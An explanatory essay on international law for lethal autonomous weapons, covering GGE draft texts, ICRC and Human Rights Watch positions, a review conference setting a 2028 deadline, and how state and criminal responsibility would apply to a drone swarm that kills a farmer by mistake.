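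The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The word "combination" is useful because a drone and a computer elsewhere could together count as one weapon. That reading would extend the rules to part of the kill chain, which CSIS wants them to cover. The scattered tanks would also be a hard case under this definition, because the operator selected the formation but the drones identified and selected each tank.

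The July 2026 draft required human judgement and control and listed measures to achieve them. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed two of these measures, an assurance that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters, and an ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Arguably, a swarm that switches from a formation to single tanks has changed its own target. Deactivating a weapon is harder when the link is jammed, and might then depend on a timer like the one the Hague rules required for drifting mines. Human Rights Watch also wanted the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control", presumably so that no government could count a limit in the software as control.

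According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft also prohibited the use of these weapons where people could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. It called for testing in realistic and varied conditions and for systems whose workings are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The ICRC supported the draft but thought it lacked two important rules. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, who may be wounded or trying to surrender, like the soldiers in Sparrow's example. The second, which the group had dropped from an earlier draft, limited targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are lawful targets only while an army is using them. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and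 then returns to civilian service. A weapon trained to recognise the bus could not distinguish its military use from its civilian use. A petrol station is not a military objective by nature either, so the deleted rule would have prohibited letting software select one as a target, regardless of who approved the flight to Zaporizhzhia.

The draft under discussion in March 2026 stated that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines (Stop Killer Robots, *Box V*, 2026). The experts had already agreed on this principle in 2019. It means that no government can answer a complaint by blaming the robot, and it conflicts with the view of some philosophers that a robot could be responsible. But the principle does not identify which person is responsible or guarantee that anyone can be held legally responsible. The draft also referred to a chain of human command and control, which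 gives an investigator a place to start.

Agreement by consensus left room for different interpretations. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to judgment and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding treaty nor the basis for one, whereas the ICRC wanted states to base such a treaty on the text. The reservation about constant control is less damaging than it sounds, since few of the text's supporters were asking for teleoperation. The claim that the text creates no new legal standard is more serious, because it could let states treat every new safeguard as an optional way of doing what they believe they already do.

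### A date in 2028

The treaty's members began a review conference in Geneva on 16 November. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and two other groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted them to start by the end of 2026.

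The conference ran into Saturday 21 November and ended with weaker wording. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, AP reported. Activists blamed mainly Russia, but also the United States, for the change. Under the convention's consensus rule, a single country can block an agreement, so the countries that most want to keep such weapons can reject limits on them. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and urged governments to start work the following Monday.

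The 2028 date is only for producing more text, so states could meet it and still have no treaty. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Supporters could negotiate one outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, in talks where no country had a veto. China, Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty, but it still led many other countries to destroy their stocks of mines.

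### How the law reaches people now

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, and a person or a state can be held responsible for an unlawful attack in three main ways. Suppose one of the drones hunting the scattered tanks mistakes a combine harvester for a tank and kills the farmer driving it.

His relatives' government could hold the attacking state responsible. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders, so nobody would need to establish which officer or programmer was at fault. Besides the farmer's death, that government would have to show that the attack broke a rule, for instance because the brigade failed to take feasible precautions to verify its target. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the law. An international court can usually hear the case only if the attacking state consents. After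 the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States paid compensation without accepting liability. The harvester case might well end the same way, though the attacking state might not pay at all.

A prosecutor could instead charge the operator who launched the drones or the commander who approved the attack, each for his own act. At the International Criminal Court, the crime of directing an attack against civilians requires intent, and these two intended to hit tanks. A defendant who didn't mean to cause a result must at least have known that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. An officer who believes there is a one-in-twenty chance of hitting a farm vehicle does not know that. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in the 2003 *Galić* trial, where the judges held that recklessness could make an attack on civilians wilful. The same launch might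 therefore be a crime under the tribunal's approach but not under the International Criminal Court's.

Intent is easier to prove if the commander received a message from the swarm after launch. If the swarm reported that the formation had scattered and that it was starting to search, and he then watched it attack farm machinery for ten minutes without ordering it to stop, it is hard to believe he thought it was attacking tanks. If jamming blocked the message, the prosecutor can rely only on what the commander knew at launch. Cutting the link therefore removes some of the best evidence against the commander, as well as his ability to stop the attack.

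Command responsibility covers superiors who did not know of a crime but should have. Just Security leaves open whether and how it would apply to the commander if the swarm broke the law. A drone cannot have the guilty mind that a war crime requires, so if the operator made an innocent mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. The doctrine would apply more readily if the operator had knowingly released the swarm over a village and the commander had ignored reports that the operator did such things.

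Some lawyers would extend the doctrine of command responsibility by treating the weapon as a subordinate. Prosecutors could then rely on the "should have known" standard, which is easier to prove than intent. The duty to punish would fit less well, since the nearest equivalent is taking the drones out of service. A simpler reform would make it an offence to release a weapon without taking reasonable steps to learn its limits. American military law already punishes neglect of duty without proof that anyone meant to hit a civilian, though the penalties are much lighter than those for a war crime.

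Whichever law applies, responsibility depends heavily on who saw the test results. If the manufacturer knew that its software sometimes confused harvesters with tanks and told the army, but the army left this out of the brigade's training, the commander may not have known about the error. The engineer knew about the error but not about the attack. A staff officer who received the report and filed it may have known enough to prevent the death, but proving that he intended it would be almost impossible. The American directive's requirements for testing, training and understandable displays at least create documents that could show who knew what. A court would still have to obtain them, and armies usually keep their weapons' error rates secret.
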